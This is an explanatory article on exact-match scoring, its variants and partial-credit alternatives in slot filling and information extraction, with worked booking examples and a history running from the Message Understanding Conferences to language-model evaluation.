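# Exact-match scoring and partial credit in slot filling and information extraction

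## Slot filling, information extraction and how exact match scores them

Slot filling and information extraction are natural language processing tasks in which a program reads ordinary text and returns values for named fields, called slots, such as a date, a price or the parties to a contract. Researchers test a program by comparing its output with gold answers, the correct values that human annotators have already recorded for the same texts. They usually score the output by exact match, which gives 1 to an output that equals the gold answer and 0 to any other.

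Exact match dates from a time when programs extracted their answers from the input text. Language models generate their answers and may express a correct value in words the annotator did not use. Exact match counts this as an error, though a human reader would not.

### The two tasks

Slot filling comes from task-oriented dialogue systems, which book flights, play songs or block bank cards on request. The survey *Recent Neural Methods on Slot Filling and Intent Classification* (Louvan and Magnini, 2020) uses the example "I want to listen to Hey Jude by The Beatles". The system has to recognise the intent, which is what the user wants done (play a song), and then find the values that the intent needs, here a song title and an artist. Each intent has its own slots, which for blocking a card would include the owner's name and the card number.

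Information extraction starts from documents, and its simplest task is to find named entities, the phrases that name people, organisations or places. Relation extraction links them (Tim Wagner is a spokesman for American Airlines), event extraction finds things that happened, and template filling gathers the participants, times and amounts of an event into one record. Reading invoices and forms is the same kind of work, with fields like "total due". In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a news story in which United Airlines raises its fares and American Airlines follows. The finished record has a lead airline, a follower, an amount ($6) and an effective date, 2006-10-26. Unlike the other values, the full date isn't in the article, which has only the word "Thursday", so the program must work out which Thursday that was.

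A value can be a piece of the text or something derived from it. Many systems called slot fillers only handle pieces of the text. Weld, Huang and colleagues (2021) remark in *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* that the name may be a misnomer for these systems, because they attach a label such as "city" to certain words, whereas filling the slot would mean giving it a value such as "Sydney". Most of the trouble with exact match comes from this difference between labelling words and giving a slot a value.

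Suppose a customer writes to a restaurant's booking system, "Book a table for four at the Blue Door on Friday 12 March at 7 pm." An annotator has marked four values in this message, and a language model returns four.

| Slot | Gold answer | Model's output | Same string? | Same after dropping case, punctuation and articles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Blue Door | The Blue Door | no | yes |
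| Party size | four | 4 | no | no |
| Date | Friday 12 March | 2027-03-12 | no | no |
| Time | 7 pm | 7 pm | yes | yes |

A waiter would accept all four of the model's values. Under strict comparison, only one of the four slots is correct, so the whole booking is wrong. Differences like these, in wording, format or extent but not in meaning, are called surface variation.

### Four rules under one name

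Researchers use the term "exact match" for at least four different rules.

The simplest form of exact match is string equality, where the two values must be the same sequence of characters. In the booking, only "7 pm" passes. If annotators have supplied several gold answers, the output may equal any one of them, so the party size would have passed if the annotator had listed "4" as well as "four". *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) formally defines a candidate c as an exact match for a set of references A if and only if c is a member of A. Often, though, the set has only one member. According to *Beyond Exact Match* (2026), which concerns product data, benchmarks that rely on partly automatic annotation keep one canonical value per attribute.

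Most scorers relax string equality by normalising both values, or rewriting them in a common form, before comparing them. A widely copied recipe comes from question answering, where each question is in effect one slot. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, ignored punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Later papers give a slightly longer list of steps. *BOS Summary* (2026), for example, puts everything in lower case, strips punctuation and articles, and collapses repeated spaces. Under that recipe the restaurant in the booking passes, because both strings become "blue door". The party size still fails. Human testers lost marks in a similar way in *Quasar* (Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen, 2017), a set of trivia and programming questions, when they typed "0" where the gold answer was "zero". The date also fails, because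 "2027-03-12" becomes "20270312", which still doesn't match "friday 12 march". Matching these two slots takes a normaliser that can interpret numbers and dates. For the date, it also needs to know when the conversation took place, because 12 March fell on a Friday in 2021 and does so again in 2027.

Normalisation can also remove too much. The usual recipe strips the English article "a", and *IndoNutriQA* (2026), an Indonesian benchmark on clinical nutrition, found that this turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin". A model that answers "vitamin" when the reference is "vitamin A" therefore gets full marks under exact match. Of the benchmark's 911 reference answers, 67 contain a standalone "a". Every normaliser reflects someone's choice of which differences to ignore, and the choices that suit English trivia may not suit nutrients.

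Because the lists vary, reported exact-match scores mean different things. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) tests how well models read the data that software tools return. It ignores differences in spacing, capitals, list order, duplicates and rounding, but still calls the result exact match. Its scores are not comparable with scores based on raw string equality.

Under the third rule, equality of span and label, an output is correct only if it has the same span and slot name as the gold answer. A span is a continuous stretch of the text, defined by where it starts and ends. In the booking request, the gold span for the restaurant is the eighth and ninth words. A system that marks the seventh to ninth words, including "the", gets the slot wrong.

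Finally, a scorer can require the whole record to match. Weld and colleagues call the dialogue version semantic accuracy, the share of sentences in which the intent and every slot label are right. *GL-GIN* (2021), which presents a model for the joint task, calls it "overall accuracy". If one slot doesn't match, the whole record fails, so the booking scores 0 with or without the light normalisation.

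### Precision, recall and F1

A system may return values that the annotators never marked, or miss some that they did. Researchers therefore count three things: outputs that match a gold answer, outputs that match none, and gold answers that no output matches. Precision is the share of the system's outputs that are right. Recall is the share of the gold answers that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

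F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the booking, the model returned four values and one equals its gold answer, so precision is 1/4. The annotator marked four values and the model matched one of them, so recall is also 1/4. F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.5, which is 0.25. Precision and recall are equal here because the model returned as many values as the annotator marked. A model that skips slots or fills extra ones will have different precision and recall. Over a whole test set, most slot-filling papers pool the counts for all slot types before dividing, which Weld and colleagues describe as micro-averaging, so frequent slots weigh more than rare ones.

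### How the convention spread from CoNLL-2003

Exact span-and-label F1 owes much of its standing to the 2003 shared task of the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL), which covered named entities in English and German news and drew sixteen systems. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, describe data files with one word per line, each with a tag that shows whether the word is inside an entity and of which type: person, organisation, location or miscellaneous. In their sample sentence, a U.N. official named Ekeus heads for Baghdad, and the correct answer has three tagged entities. A system gets credit for an entity only when its answer exactly matches the annotators'.

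The Message Understanding Conferences, the American extraction contests of the decade before, had given half credit for partly right answers, and the later ACE programme also had a partial-credit scheme. In *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, a blog post critical of F1, Manning (2006) offers a sociological reason why such schemes did not catch on. He says machine-learning researchers reacted badly to any scoring system that was too complicated to write on a napkin and had constants that looked arbitrary. The CoNLL rule is simple enough to pass that test. *SeqScore* (2021), which describes a scoring tool, observes that the field was still evaluating entity recognition in largely the same way.

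Slot filling inherited the exact-match rule because it too had become a word-tagging task. Researchers annotate each word of a request in the BIO format, where B marks the beginning of a slot value, I its continuation, and O a word outside any slot. In the booking request, "Blue" is B-restaurant, "Door" is I-restaurant and "Book" is O. Models and scoring scripts built for one word-tagging task also work on another, and Weld and colleagues find that conlleval, the script for the CoNLL tasks, is regularly used for slot filling. Louvan and Magnini note that a system therefore gets no credit for predicting the right label with a wrong boundary.

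Taggers performed well enough on this. On ATIS, a set of spoken questions about air travel that was the main slot-filling benchmark for years, the best systems had passed an F1 of 98% by the time of Weld and colleagues' survey.

### Why the rule suits taggers better than writers

A tagger only labels the words it receives, so it cannot answer "4" to the booking request, which does not contain that word. It can make four kinds of error: a wrong label, a wrong boundary, a missed entity, or an entity marked where there is none. Even boundary errors are partly a matter of training, because the tagger learned from thousands of examples in which the same annotators either did or did not include "the". Under these conditions, matching the gold answer exactly is nearly the same as being right.

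A model that writes its answer is under no such constraint, and the first problem is that it may misreport where an entity is. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open models (trained them further on examples of the task) to report entities in five different formats. When the models copied out the sentence with brackets around each entity, their average F1 on two standard datasets was 91.9. When the same models had to list each entity in the same data with the numbers of its first and last characters, it was 53.9. These models count characters badly, so a scorer that relies on their counts measures how well they count.

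A scorer also cannot always recover the position afterwards by looking the string up. *NER4all or Context is All You Need* (2025), a study of historical texts, reports that the language model tended to "correct" supposed mistakes in the source and to change hyphenation. The researchers had to use an approximate search that tolerated one wrong character in every five to find the model's entities in the original.

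The common solution is to ignore positions and compare strings. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* so that they could score taggers and language models in the same way. They reduced every output to a pair of label and text, normalized the characters and surrounding spaces, and removed duplicates within each sentence. This reduced 15,119 annotated mentions to 12,919 distinct pairs. Ignoring positions loses some information. Given "a table for seven at seven", a model that returns "seven" as the party size may have taken it from the wrong word, and comparing strings can't reveal that.

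Without positions, the score depends entirely on wording. Han and colleagues told their models to copy the original expressions from the text, but fine-tuning makes models do this more reliably. In the error analysis by Zhan and colleagues, a fine-tuned Llama model never produced an entity that was absent from the input, and on the CoNLL-2003 data the fine-tuned models scored about as well as the best taggers. Generated answers can therefore score well under exact match. But exact match assumes that a correct answer will have the same wording as the annotators' answer, and this fails when a model works from instructions alone and has never seen how the annotators write their answers. It also fails when the program must derive the value, as with the Thursday in the airline story, because 2006-10-26 can't be copied from the text.

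### What speaks for exact match

Raschka, who writes on machine learning, recommends exact match wherever the expected answer has one canonical form, because such automated checks are reproducible, inexpensive and easy to audit. Anyone who doubts a score can compare the predicted string with the expected one. He adds that the normalisation should follow from the task, and that nobody should adjust it after looking at the model's mistakes.

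Exact match also has no threshold to tune. A rule that accepts outputs similar to the gold answer needs a cutoff for how similar they must be. Even *Beyond Exact Match*, which argues for replacing the strict rule, concedes that the choice of threshold is somewhat ad hoc and that fuzzy matching accepts some partial matches that are wrong. A second language model can make the decision instead, but *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* describes its model judge as lenient, with a high rate of false positives.

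Exact-match scores are still not fully reproducible. Lignos and Kamyab (2020), in *If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come*, compared two scorers on the CoNLL-2003 English data and found F1 scores about 0.5 points apart. The scorers differed only in how they handled improper tag sequences, such as a continuation tag with no beginning tag before it. The two best English systems in the original contest were about as far apart (88.76 and 88.31).

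Exact match is most justified when another program will look up the value literally. A card number with one wrong digit is almost identical to the right one, but using it blocks somebody else's card. In the booking example, if the restaurant's software accepts dates only in the form 2027-03-12, the model's output is the only usable value, and the annotator's "Friday 12 March" would make the booking fail. Exact match is then the right test for that slot, but the gold answer needs changing. Some evaluations now choose a scoring method for each slot. *Learning to structure data from user-generated thematic corpora* (2026) keeps exact match for attributes with an exact value, computes F1 over the items of a list, and has a language model rate free text for similarity.

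Exact match can also be defended as a way to rank systems, even though it rejects some correct answers. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one annotator's answer to each SQuAD question against the other annotators' answers, the exact-match score was 77.0%. The annotators mostly agreed but differed over inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", so a score of 77% does not mean that 23% of the answers are wrong. Dhingra and colleagues call the metric far from perfect but suggest that comparisons between systems may still be meaningful. That may hold if every system loses about the same share of its answers to wording, but a trained tagger and a prompted model do not. When Han and colleagues also accepted any output that contained the gold string or lay inside it, the F1 of one of their two taggers rose from 0.764 to 0.836, and that of the best prompted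 model rose from 0.218 to 0.337. The prompted model gained far more in proportion but remained a long way behind, so wording accounts for only a small part of the gap between those two.

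## The arithmetic of exact match

Some simple algebra shows how differences in wording become lost points, and when they change the order of systems. Let c be the share of slots that a model gets right in meaning, and let v be the share of those correct slots that it words differently from the gold answer. Assume for now that a wrong value never matches by accident. Then

exact-match score = c × (1 − v)

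and the shortfall, the difference between c and the score, is cv.

For a given v, exact match understates a model's accuracy by more as the model improves. If it rejects 20% of correct answers over wording (v = 0.2), a model that gets half its slots right loses 10 points, and one that gets 90% right loses 18. Those rejected answers make up 17% of the weaker model's apparent errors and 64% of the stronger model's. On a benchmark where models already do well, most of the remaining "errors" may be correct answers.

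### Level and ranking

A score can be wrong in level, meaning that it is too low or too high as an estimate of c, and still put systems in the right order. If all systems have the same v, exact match multiplies every c by the same factor. The gaps between systems shrink, but nobody changes places. The ranking is at risk when v differs between them, as in this invented pair:

| | Right in meaning (c) | Worded differently (v) | Exact-match score |
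|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.675 |

Model B gets more slots right but scores 8.5 points lower. With these values of c and A's v at 0.05, B scores lower than A when its own v exceeds about 0.16.

The score alone isn't enough to tell which situation applies. A model with c = 0.95 and v = 0.20 would score 0.76, the same as Model A, so somebody has to read a sample of the failures.

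Real systems can differ in v by at least as much as A and B do. If the more lenient rule that Han and colleagues applied to Japanese clinical text roughly tracks meaning, v was about 0.09 for their tagger and 0.35 for the best prompted model. In that case the tagger was the better system, and exact match exaggerated its lead instead of reversing it. Exact match can reverse a ranking only if the model that is better at the task is worse at imitating the annotators. This could plausibly happen when a strong general model is compared with a smaller one trained on the benchmark's own data.

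### Whole records

Record-level scoring magnifies these effects. If a record has five slots that succeed or fail independently, the share of records that are entirely right is the per-slot success rate raised to the fifth power. That share is 0.33 for Model A and 0.59 for Model B, but their exact-match scores are 0.25 and 0.14. Model B gets almost twice as many records right as Model A, yet its score is little more than half of A's.

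Assuming that slot errors are independent simplifies the arithmetic, but the assumption is often poor because models repeat their wording habits. Suppose each record has five slots, one of them a date, and a model gets every slot right but always writes dates in a format the annotators did not use. Its slot score is 0.80 and no record passes, whereas independence would predict a pass rate of 0.80⁵, or 33%. If the same number of failures were concentrated in a fifth of the records, 80% would pass. Neither the record-level score nor the slot-level score can therefore be calculated from the other alone.

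In *Towards Temporal Knowledge-Base Creation for Fine-Grained Opinion Analysis with Language Models*, Negi, Ojha and colleagues (2025) avoided record-level scoring for this reason. They used language models to extract opinions, each a small record with parts such as a target, a holder and a sentiment, and scored the parts separately.

### Why a near miss costs more than an omission

F1 adds a further penalty for values that are almost right. An output that differs slightly from the gold answer counts as a false positive because it matches nothing, and the unmatched gold answer counts as a false negative. A model that leaves the slot empty produces only the false negative.

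Suppose a text has ten gold values, and one system returns eight of them exactly and omits the other two. Its precision is 8/8, its recall is 8/10 and its F1 is 0.89. A second system returns the same eight and near misses for the other two, such as "The Blue Door" for "Blue Door". Its precision and recall are both 8/10, so its F1 is only 0.80, even though it has given the user more.

Manning made this argument in the 2006 blog post on named entity recognition. There, a system gets one demerit for omitting or inventing an entity and at least two for a wrong label or boundary. If the gold answer is one company, "Smith and Newcomb and Co.", and the system returns two people and a company called "Co.", it gets four demerits. Manning concluded that a system tuned for F1 will learn not to mark an entity when it is moderately uncertain.

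How uncertain does it have to be? F1 is equal to 2 × hits / (gold answers + outputs). One more output adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction and, if it matches, 2 to the top. A doubtful answer therefore raises the expected F1 only if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1, which in the example is 0.44. Suppose a model has found the right restaurant but has only a 40% chance of writing the name as the annotator did. It would score better, on average, by leaving the slot empty. (This applies only where empty slots are allowed to lower the count of outputs. If the score is plain accuracy over a fixed set of slots, an omission and a near miss cost the same.)

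Manning also counted how often the double penalty applied. On part of the CoNLL-2003 English data, Manning's own system made 887 errors, of which 649 had a wrong label, a wrong boundary or both. Of these, 472 had the right boundary but the wrong label, and only 102 had just a wrong boundary. So most of the doubly penalised errors in that news text were not surface variation, although some were close calls, such as whether "Leeds" in "the Leeds stadium" is a city or a football club. Manning expected many more boundary errors in biology, where it is often unclear whether the name of a gene includes the word "human". *Exploring the boundaries* gives one measure of the effect. Its system for finding gene and protein names scored 83.2 by exact match and 85.62 with the partial-credit scorer of the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC).

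The organisers of those conferences had already noticed the problem. In *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, Chinchor and Sundheim observe that precision and recall treat a wrong value as both a spurious value and a missing one. For the fifth conference they adopted an error rate that counts it once, under which the two systems in the example above would tie. Yet this error rate and F1 ranked the competing systems identically, so the double penalty changed the scores in that contest but not the ranking. This fits Manning's own view that many measures work acceptably until somebody optimises for them.

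### The ceiling set by annotators

A gold answer is one annotator's choice, or a settlement between several, and another competent annotator would often have chosen a different span. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) uses the full annotation record of a benchmark for finding personal information in six languages, where two annotators independently labelled nearly all of the 24,939 texts. Scoring one annotator against the other by exact span and label gave an F1 of 79.6, ranging from 71.7 in Arabic to 87.8 in Chinese. When the annotators chose the same span, they gave it the same label 96.7% of the time. They differed over whether, for example, a title is part of a name or a country code is part of a phone number.

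Agreement is lower where the slots are more abstract. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese-SkillSpan*, asked two experts to mark the skills in Chinese job advertisements and measured an F1 of 0.532 between them. *Towards understanding policy design through text-as-data approaches*, which covers European Union climate and energy laws, reports 0.37 between annotators who had trained together over several dozen meetings. Boundary differences explain only part of the disagreement. Accepting overlapping spans as well raised agreement to 0.624 on the job advertisements and 0.49 on the laws, about a fifth of the way to full agreement in each case. Much of the remaining disagreement must come from cases where one annotator marked a phrase and the other didn't, or where they gave it different labels.

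A program can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, so the agreement figure is not a strict ceiling, though researchers often treat it as one. Suppose annotators include "the" in restaurant names 80% of the time, at random. Two of them will make the same choice in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A program that always includes "the" will match either annotator in 80% of cases. It does better than a second human because it consistently makes the more common choice, but it still can't reach 100%.

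*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed the same thing by simulation. They created two artificial annotators who gave yes-or-no labels with some randomness, and trained a simple model on a mixture of their labels. The annotators agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.58, while the model agreed with them at 0.67. This advantage can disappear when the model lacks information that the annotators used. The paper also cites a review by Boguslav and Cohen, which found 20 real systems that had beaten human agreement. ChatGPT's result on the job advertisements seems to be another case, since it scored 0.67 against the final gold answers, compared with the experts' 0.532. But language models had drafted those gold answers before people corrected them, which may have helped ChatGPT.

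So annotator disagreement limits exact-match scores, but the limit is higher than the agreement figure. A system gets closer to that limit if it has learned which choice annotators make more often, and a model that has seen no annotated examples has little chance to learn this.

Disagreement between annotators can also change the ranking. Kulshreshtha and colleagues scored each annotator's labels against the benchmark's official gold answers, then scored the same labels against a fresh annotation by independent experts. Annotator A fell from 91.62 to 86.67 and annotator B from 88.79 to 86.79, which erased A's lead of 2.83 points. A had led because the production process nearly always kept A's version by default when the two disagreed and nobody adjudicated. In Hindi, A went from 3.97 points ahead to 1.30 behind, though that final gap is too small to establish that B was better. These are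 scores for people, and the effect on models may be larger or smaller. A model trained on the official answers would presumably pick up A's habits and share A's advantage.

### Steady progress that looks sudden

All-or-nothing scores also distort how progress looks over time. Suppose the share of correct slots rises evenly through successive models, from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the slots are independent, the share of perfect ten-slot records rises from 0.001 to 0.006, 0.03, 0.11 and 0.35. On a chart, these scores look like a long period of failure followed by a breakthrough.

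In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this arithmetic in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to challenge the well-known claim that language models have "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models and appear abruptly and unpredictably in large ones. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token is right with probability p, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability about p^L, and the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). As p increases, p^L can rise sharply while L(1 − p) falls steadily. Tokens aren't really independent, as the paper notes in a footnote, but the formula still gives curves of roughly the observed shape.

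They then tested the idea on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, scores on the longer answers jumped suddenly as the models got larger. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to produce the right answer, scores improved gradually. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact string match or a multiple-choice grade.

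Later work has narrowed this conclusion. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one edit away but wrong by 7,000. A smooth curve under such a score may show only that the wrong answers are starting to look more like the right one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a similar objection to the Brier score, a continuous measure of error for multiple-choice questions. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on the same option can score 1.5, while one that spreads it evenly scores 0.75, a much better result even though neither model uses the question.

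Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found jumps that the choice of metric can't explain. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random starting point at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, models tended to fall clearly into one of two groups, those that could do the task and those that mostly could not. The probability of landing in the successful group rose fairly smoothly with size. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous error score. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similarly abrupt gains within single training runs, when a model learns the attention patterns that a task needs.

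Exact match can therefore make steady progress appear as a sudden jump, though some jumps have other causes. In extraction, an easy way to check is to plot the slot-level score next to the record-level score. If the slot-level score rises steadily while the record-level score jumps, the arithmetic of exact match is enough to explain the jump.

### When exact match is too generous

So far the assumption has been that a wrong value never matches. Dropping it adds a term. If g is the share of wrongly handled slots whose value happens to equal the gold answer, then

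exact-match score = c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × g

With c = 0.80, v = 0.05 and g = 0.20, the score is 0.80, which equals c only because the two errors cancel.

The booking for "a table for seven at seven" is one source of g, since a model can take the party size from the time and still match. Similarly, a model that always copies the invoice date into the "payment due" slot is right whenever payment is due the same day. This does no harm on those invoices, but the score overstates how well the model will do when the dates differ. Slots with few possible values are worse, because a blind guess at a yes-or-no slot matches about half the time. Weak systems gain the most from lucky matches because they have more slots they would otherwise get wrong. On yes-or-no slots with g at 0.5 and no wording differences, a system with c = 0.5 scores 0.75 and one with c = 0.9 scores 0.95, so a real gap of 0.4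 shrinks to 0.2.

Blank slots can distort the score more. Many forms have slots that most documents leave unfilled, so the scoring rule must specify whether an empty output counts as correct when the gold answer is also empty. Suppose a form has ten slots and the document gives values for three. If matching blanks count as correct, a program that returns nothing scores 0.70, because it matches on seven slots. A program that finds all three values but also fills four slots that should be empty scores 0.60. If the scorer instead ignores slots that are empty in both the output and the gold answer and computes F1 over the values, the first program scores 0 and the second scores 0.60.

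Chinchor and Sundheim left matching blanks out of the official score. They remarked that counting them as correct in one of the two test sets of the previous conference, MUC-4, would have changed the rankings of all 17 systems. The biggest changes would have come from immature systems that left most slots empty. For Chinchor and Sundheim, the main issue was whether a system leaves a slot blank because it has determined that there is no value or because it has failed to find one. The output is the same in both cases.

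They accepted that leaving blanks out may seem unreasonable to someone who wants to use the system. A lawyer who asks whether a contract has a termination date needs to trust the answer "none". Precision partly addresses this, because a value invented for an empty slot counts as a false positive. But it doesn't show how many empty slots the system could have filled wrongly, and inventing four dates across five contracts that have none is much worse than inventing four across five hundred. Reporting accuracy on empty slots separately shows this difference without improving the ranking of a program that returns nothing.

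## Partial credit for a single value

Under exact match, "The Blue Door" scores 0 against the gold answer "Blue Door", and so does the name of a different restaurant. Partial-credit metrics are meant to distinguish these cases by giving a score between 0 and 1 to an output that is close to the gold answer or partly right. The oldest scheme relied largely on human judgement. Later ones compare words, characters, positions in the text or numerical representations of meaning, and the same output can score 1 on one metric and 0 on another.

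### Half credit in the Message Understanding Conferences

The third conference (MUC-3, 1991) had systems read news reports about terrorism and fill in a template with slots for the date, the place, the perpetrators and the victims. The scoring program counted identical values as correct. For many of the others it asked a person to choose between correct, partly correct and incorrect. Chinchor, in *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics*, gives the formulas:

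recall = (correct + 0.5 × partial) / possible

precision = (correct + 0.5 × partial) / actual

"Possible" is the number of values the answer key calls for, and "actual" is the number the system returned. In a sample score report, the slot for the place of the incident had 118 possible values, of which 88 were correct and 24 partly correct. With half credit for the partly correct values, recall was (88 + 12)/118, or 85%. Without half credit, it would have been 75%.

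*Guidelines for Interactive Scoring*, the instructions for the human scorers, allowed full marks for a value that differed from the key only in "nonessential modifiers", such as "THE 3 PEASANTS" for "PEASANTS". "The Blue Door" would have received full marks. Scorers gave half credit for values like "TORRES" where the key had "ALBERTO ROBERTO TORRES", or a single day where the key had a two-day range. The program itself gave half credit for "GUN" where the key had "MACHINE GUN", because a short hierarchy of weapons listed one under the other.

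An answer could get half a mark whether it differed from the key only in wording or named the wrong place. Scorers could give it for "U.S." where the key had "UNITED STATES". The program gave it automatically for Cali when the attack had happened in Medellín, because both cities are in Colombia.

The human scorers had also built the systems. Under the guidelines, they were to score when rested, be as objective as they could, and count any doubtful answer as incorrect.

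Half credit softens the double penalty that F1 imposes on near misses. In the earlier example with ten gold values, the system with two near misses scored 0.80 and the one with two omissions scored 0.89. If a scorer judges both near misses partly correct, the first system's score rises to 0.90, slightly above the second's.

The error rate that MUC-5 (1993) adopted widened that gap, because it too counted partly correct answers at half weight:

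error per response fill = (incorrect + 0.5 × partial + missing + spurious) / (correct + partial + incorrect + missing + spurious)

The system with two omissions now has an error of 2/10, and the one with two near misses has an error of 1/10. Chinchor and Sundheim thought the double penalty was especially hard to justify for a partly correct answer.

By then, though, half credit hardly affected the totals. In the sample report that Chinchor and Sundheim print, 149 of 12,125 possible values were partly correct, and giving them half credit raised recall by 0.6 percentage points.

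### Why the half credit disappeared

The scorer for MUC-6 (1995) had no category for partly correct answers. It compared strings after removing words such as "the", "CO" and "INC", accepted any alternative listed in the key, and counted everything else as wrong, as Chinchor and Dungca describe in *Four Scorers and Seven Years Ago*. The score reports for MUC-7 (1998) still had a column for partly correct answers, but *MUC-7 Test Scores* says that "no partial credit was given" and doesn't explain why.

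Automation is the most likely reason the half credits were dropped. In the MUC-3 sample report, a person had decided 37 of the 61 half credits, and Chinchor and Dungca describe a gradual move to scoring without people. A scoring run that had taken hours for each site in MUC-5 now took ten seconds for 100 articles. Automation can't be the full explanation, because the program could have kept awarding the half credits that came from its own hierarchies of weapons and places. Chinchor's retrospective *MUC/MET Evaluation Trends* describes automatic slot scoring but doesn't mention partial credit.

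MUC-6 still gave a kind of partial credit for named entities, though not under that name. It scored the text of a name and its type as two separate slots, so a system that found "Chrysler" but called it a person got credit for one of the two. Separate scores also showed which part systems did better on, which half a mark for a partly right answer would have hidden. Sundheim reports in *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation* that most systems did better on the text than on the type for names of people, organisations and places, but better on the type for dates and amounts.

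### Scoring the boundary and the label separately

A later contest took the separation further. Segura-Bedmar, Martínez and Herrero-Zazo (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 9*, asked teams to find drug names in medical texts and sort them into four types, including generic drugs and brands. They scored every system in four ways:

- **Strict:** the boundaries and the type must both be right.
- **Exact boundary:** the boundaries must be right, whatever the type.
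- **Partial boundary:** an overlapping span counts, whatever the type.
- **Type:** the type must be right, and the span need only overlap the gold span.

The software package *nervaluate* implements the scheme. It gives half credit for an inexact span under the partial-boundary score and uses the MUC formulas for precision and recall. Suppose a tagger finds all four values in the booking request but includes "the" in the restaurant's name and labels the date as a time.

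| Tagger's output | Strict | Exact boundary | Partial boundary | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the Blue Door", restaurant | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Friday 12 March", time | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "four", party size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "7 pm", time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Segura-Bedmar and colleagues thought the strict score might be too restrictive for their purpose of finding drugs that interact. A system that marks only part of a drug's name can still help with that.

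In the contest, the best run had a strict F1 of 0.715. Ignoring the type raised this to 0.833, and half credit for inexact boundaries added another 0.023. Most of that run's near misses were therefore drugs labeled with the wrong type, which is a real error, and few were differences in extent. A run from the University of Turku gained more from half credit on boundaries, 0.077. It came seventh under the strict score, with 0.648, but first of all sixteen runs under the type score, with 0.777 against 0.748 for the strict winner. The better system depended on whether the user cared more about the exact name or the kind of drug.

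Giving half a mark for any overlap is crude because one extra word and ten extra words get the same score. The fuzzy score in impresso's *Evaluation settings* is cruder still, since one shared word is enough for a match. A tagger that marked the entire booking request as the restaurant's name would get a match. neleval's *Approximate matching* describes a finer rule that gives credit by the share of characters that overlap, with separate settings for precision and recall. If the correct value is "Blue Door" and the output is "the Blue Door", the output contains all nine correct characters, but has thirteen in total. It could therefore get full credit for recall and 0.69 for precision.

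All of these rules require the output's position in the text. They can't score "2027-03-12" as the booking date, because that string isn't in the request.

### Counting shared words

When only the strings are available, the simplest measure of closeness is the number of words they share. Token-overlap F1, or token F1, applies precision and recall to the words inside a single answer:

token F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the gold answer)

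"The Blue Door" has three words, "Blue Door" has two, and they share two, so their token F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.80. Rajpurkar and colleagues used token F1 alongside exact match for SQuAD. Their normalisation removes articles before scoring, so this pair would get 1.

Token F1 suits answers that contain the right phrase plus extra words. If the correct value is "Blue Door" and a model answers "You asked for the Blue Door", it scores 4/8, or 0.50, where exact match gives 0. But token F1 ignores word order, so "from Boston to Denver" gets a perfect score when the correct value is "from Denver to Boston". It also gives words like "of" and "not" the same weight as the name of the city.

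Values without spaces get no partial credit. A date such as "31.12.2023" is one word, so the same date in a different format scores 0, as does a date with a different year. In the booking, "4" shares no word with "four", and "2027-03-12" shares none with "Friday 12 March".

### Counting edits

Character-level measures can give credit inside a word. The usual one starts from the edit distance, the least number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other, and divides by length:

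edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

"The Blue Door" needs four deletions, counting the space, to become "Blue Door". The longer string has 13 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/13, or 0.69.

ANLS, the average normalised Levenshtein similarity, is the mean of these scores over all answers, with any score below 0.5 counted as 0. Peer, Schöpf and colleagues (2024), who extend the metric to nested outputs in *ANLS\**, write that it was designed for questions about text in images and allows for mistakes in character recognition. They add that typing errors in generated text also deserve a milder penalty than completely wrong answers. "Hello Wolrd" for "Hello World" gets 0.82, because the two swapped letters count as two substitutions in eleven characters. The cut-off stops unrelated strings from getting credit for letters they share by chance, so "How are you?"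 gets 0 against the same gold answer.

Scoring by edit distance works for a misread name but works badly for a wrong restaurant with a similar name. If the correct value is "Blue Door", the wrong answer "Blue Floor" is two edits away and ten characters long, so its similarity is 0.80. That is higher than the score for "The Blue Door", which is the right restaurant.

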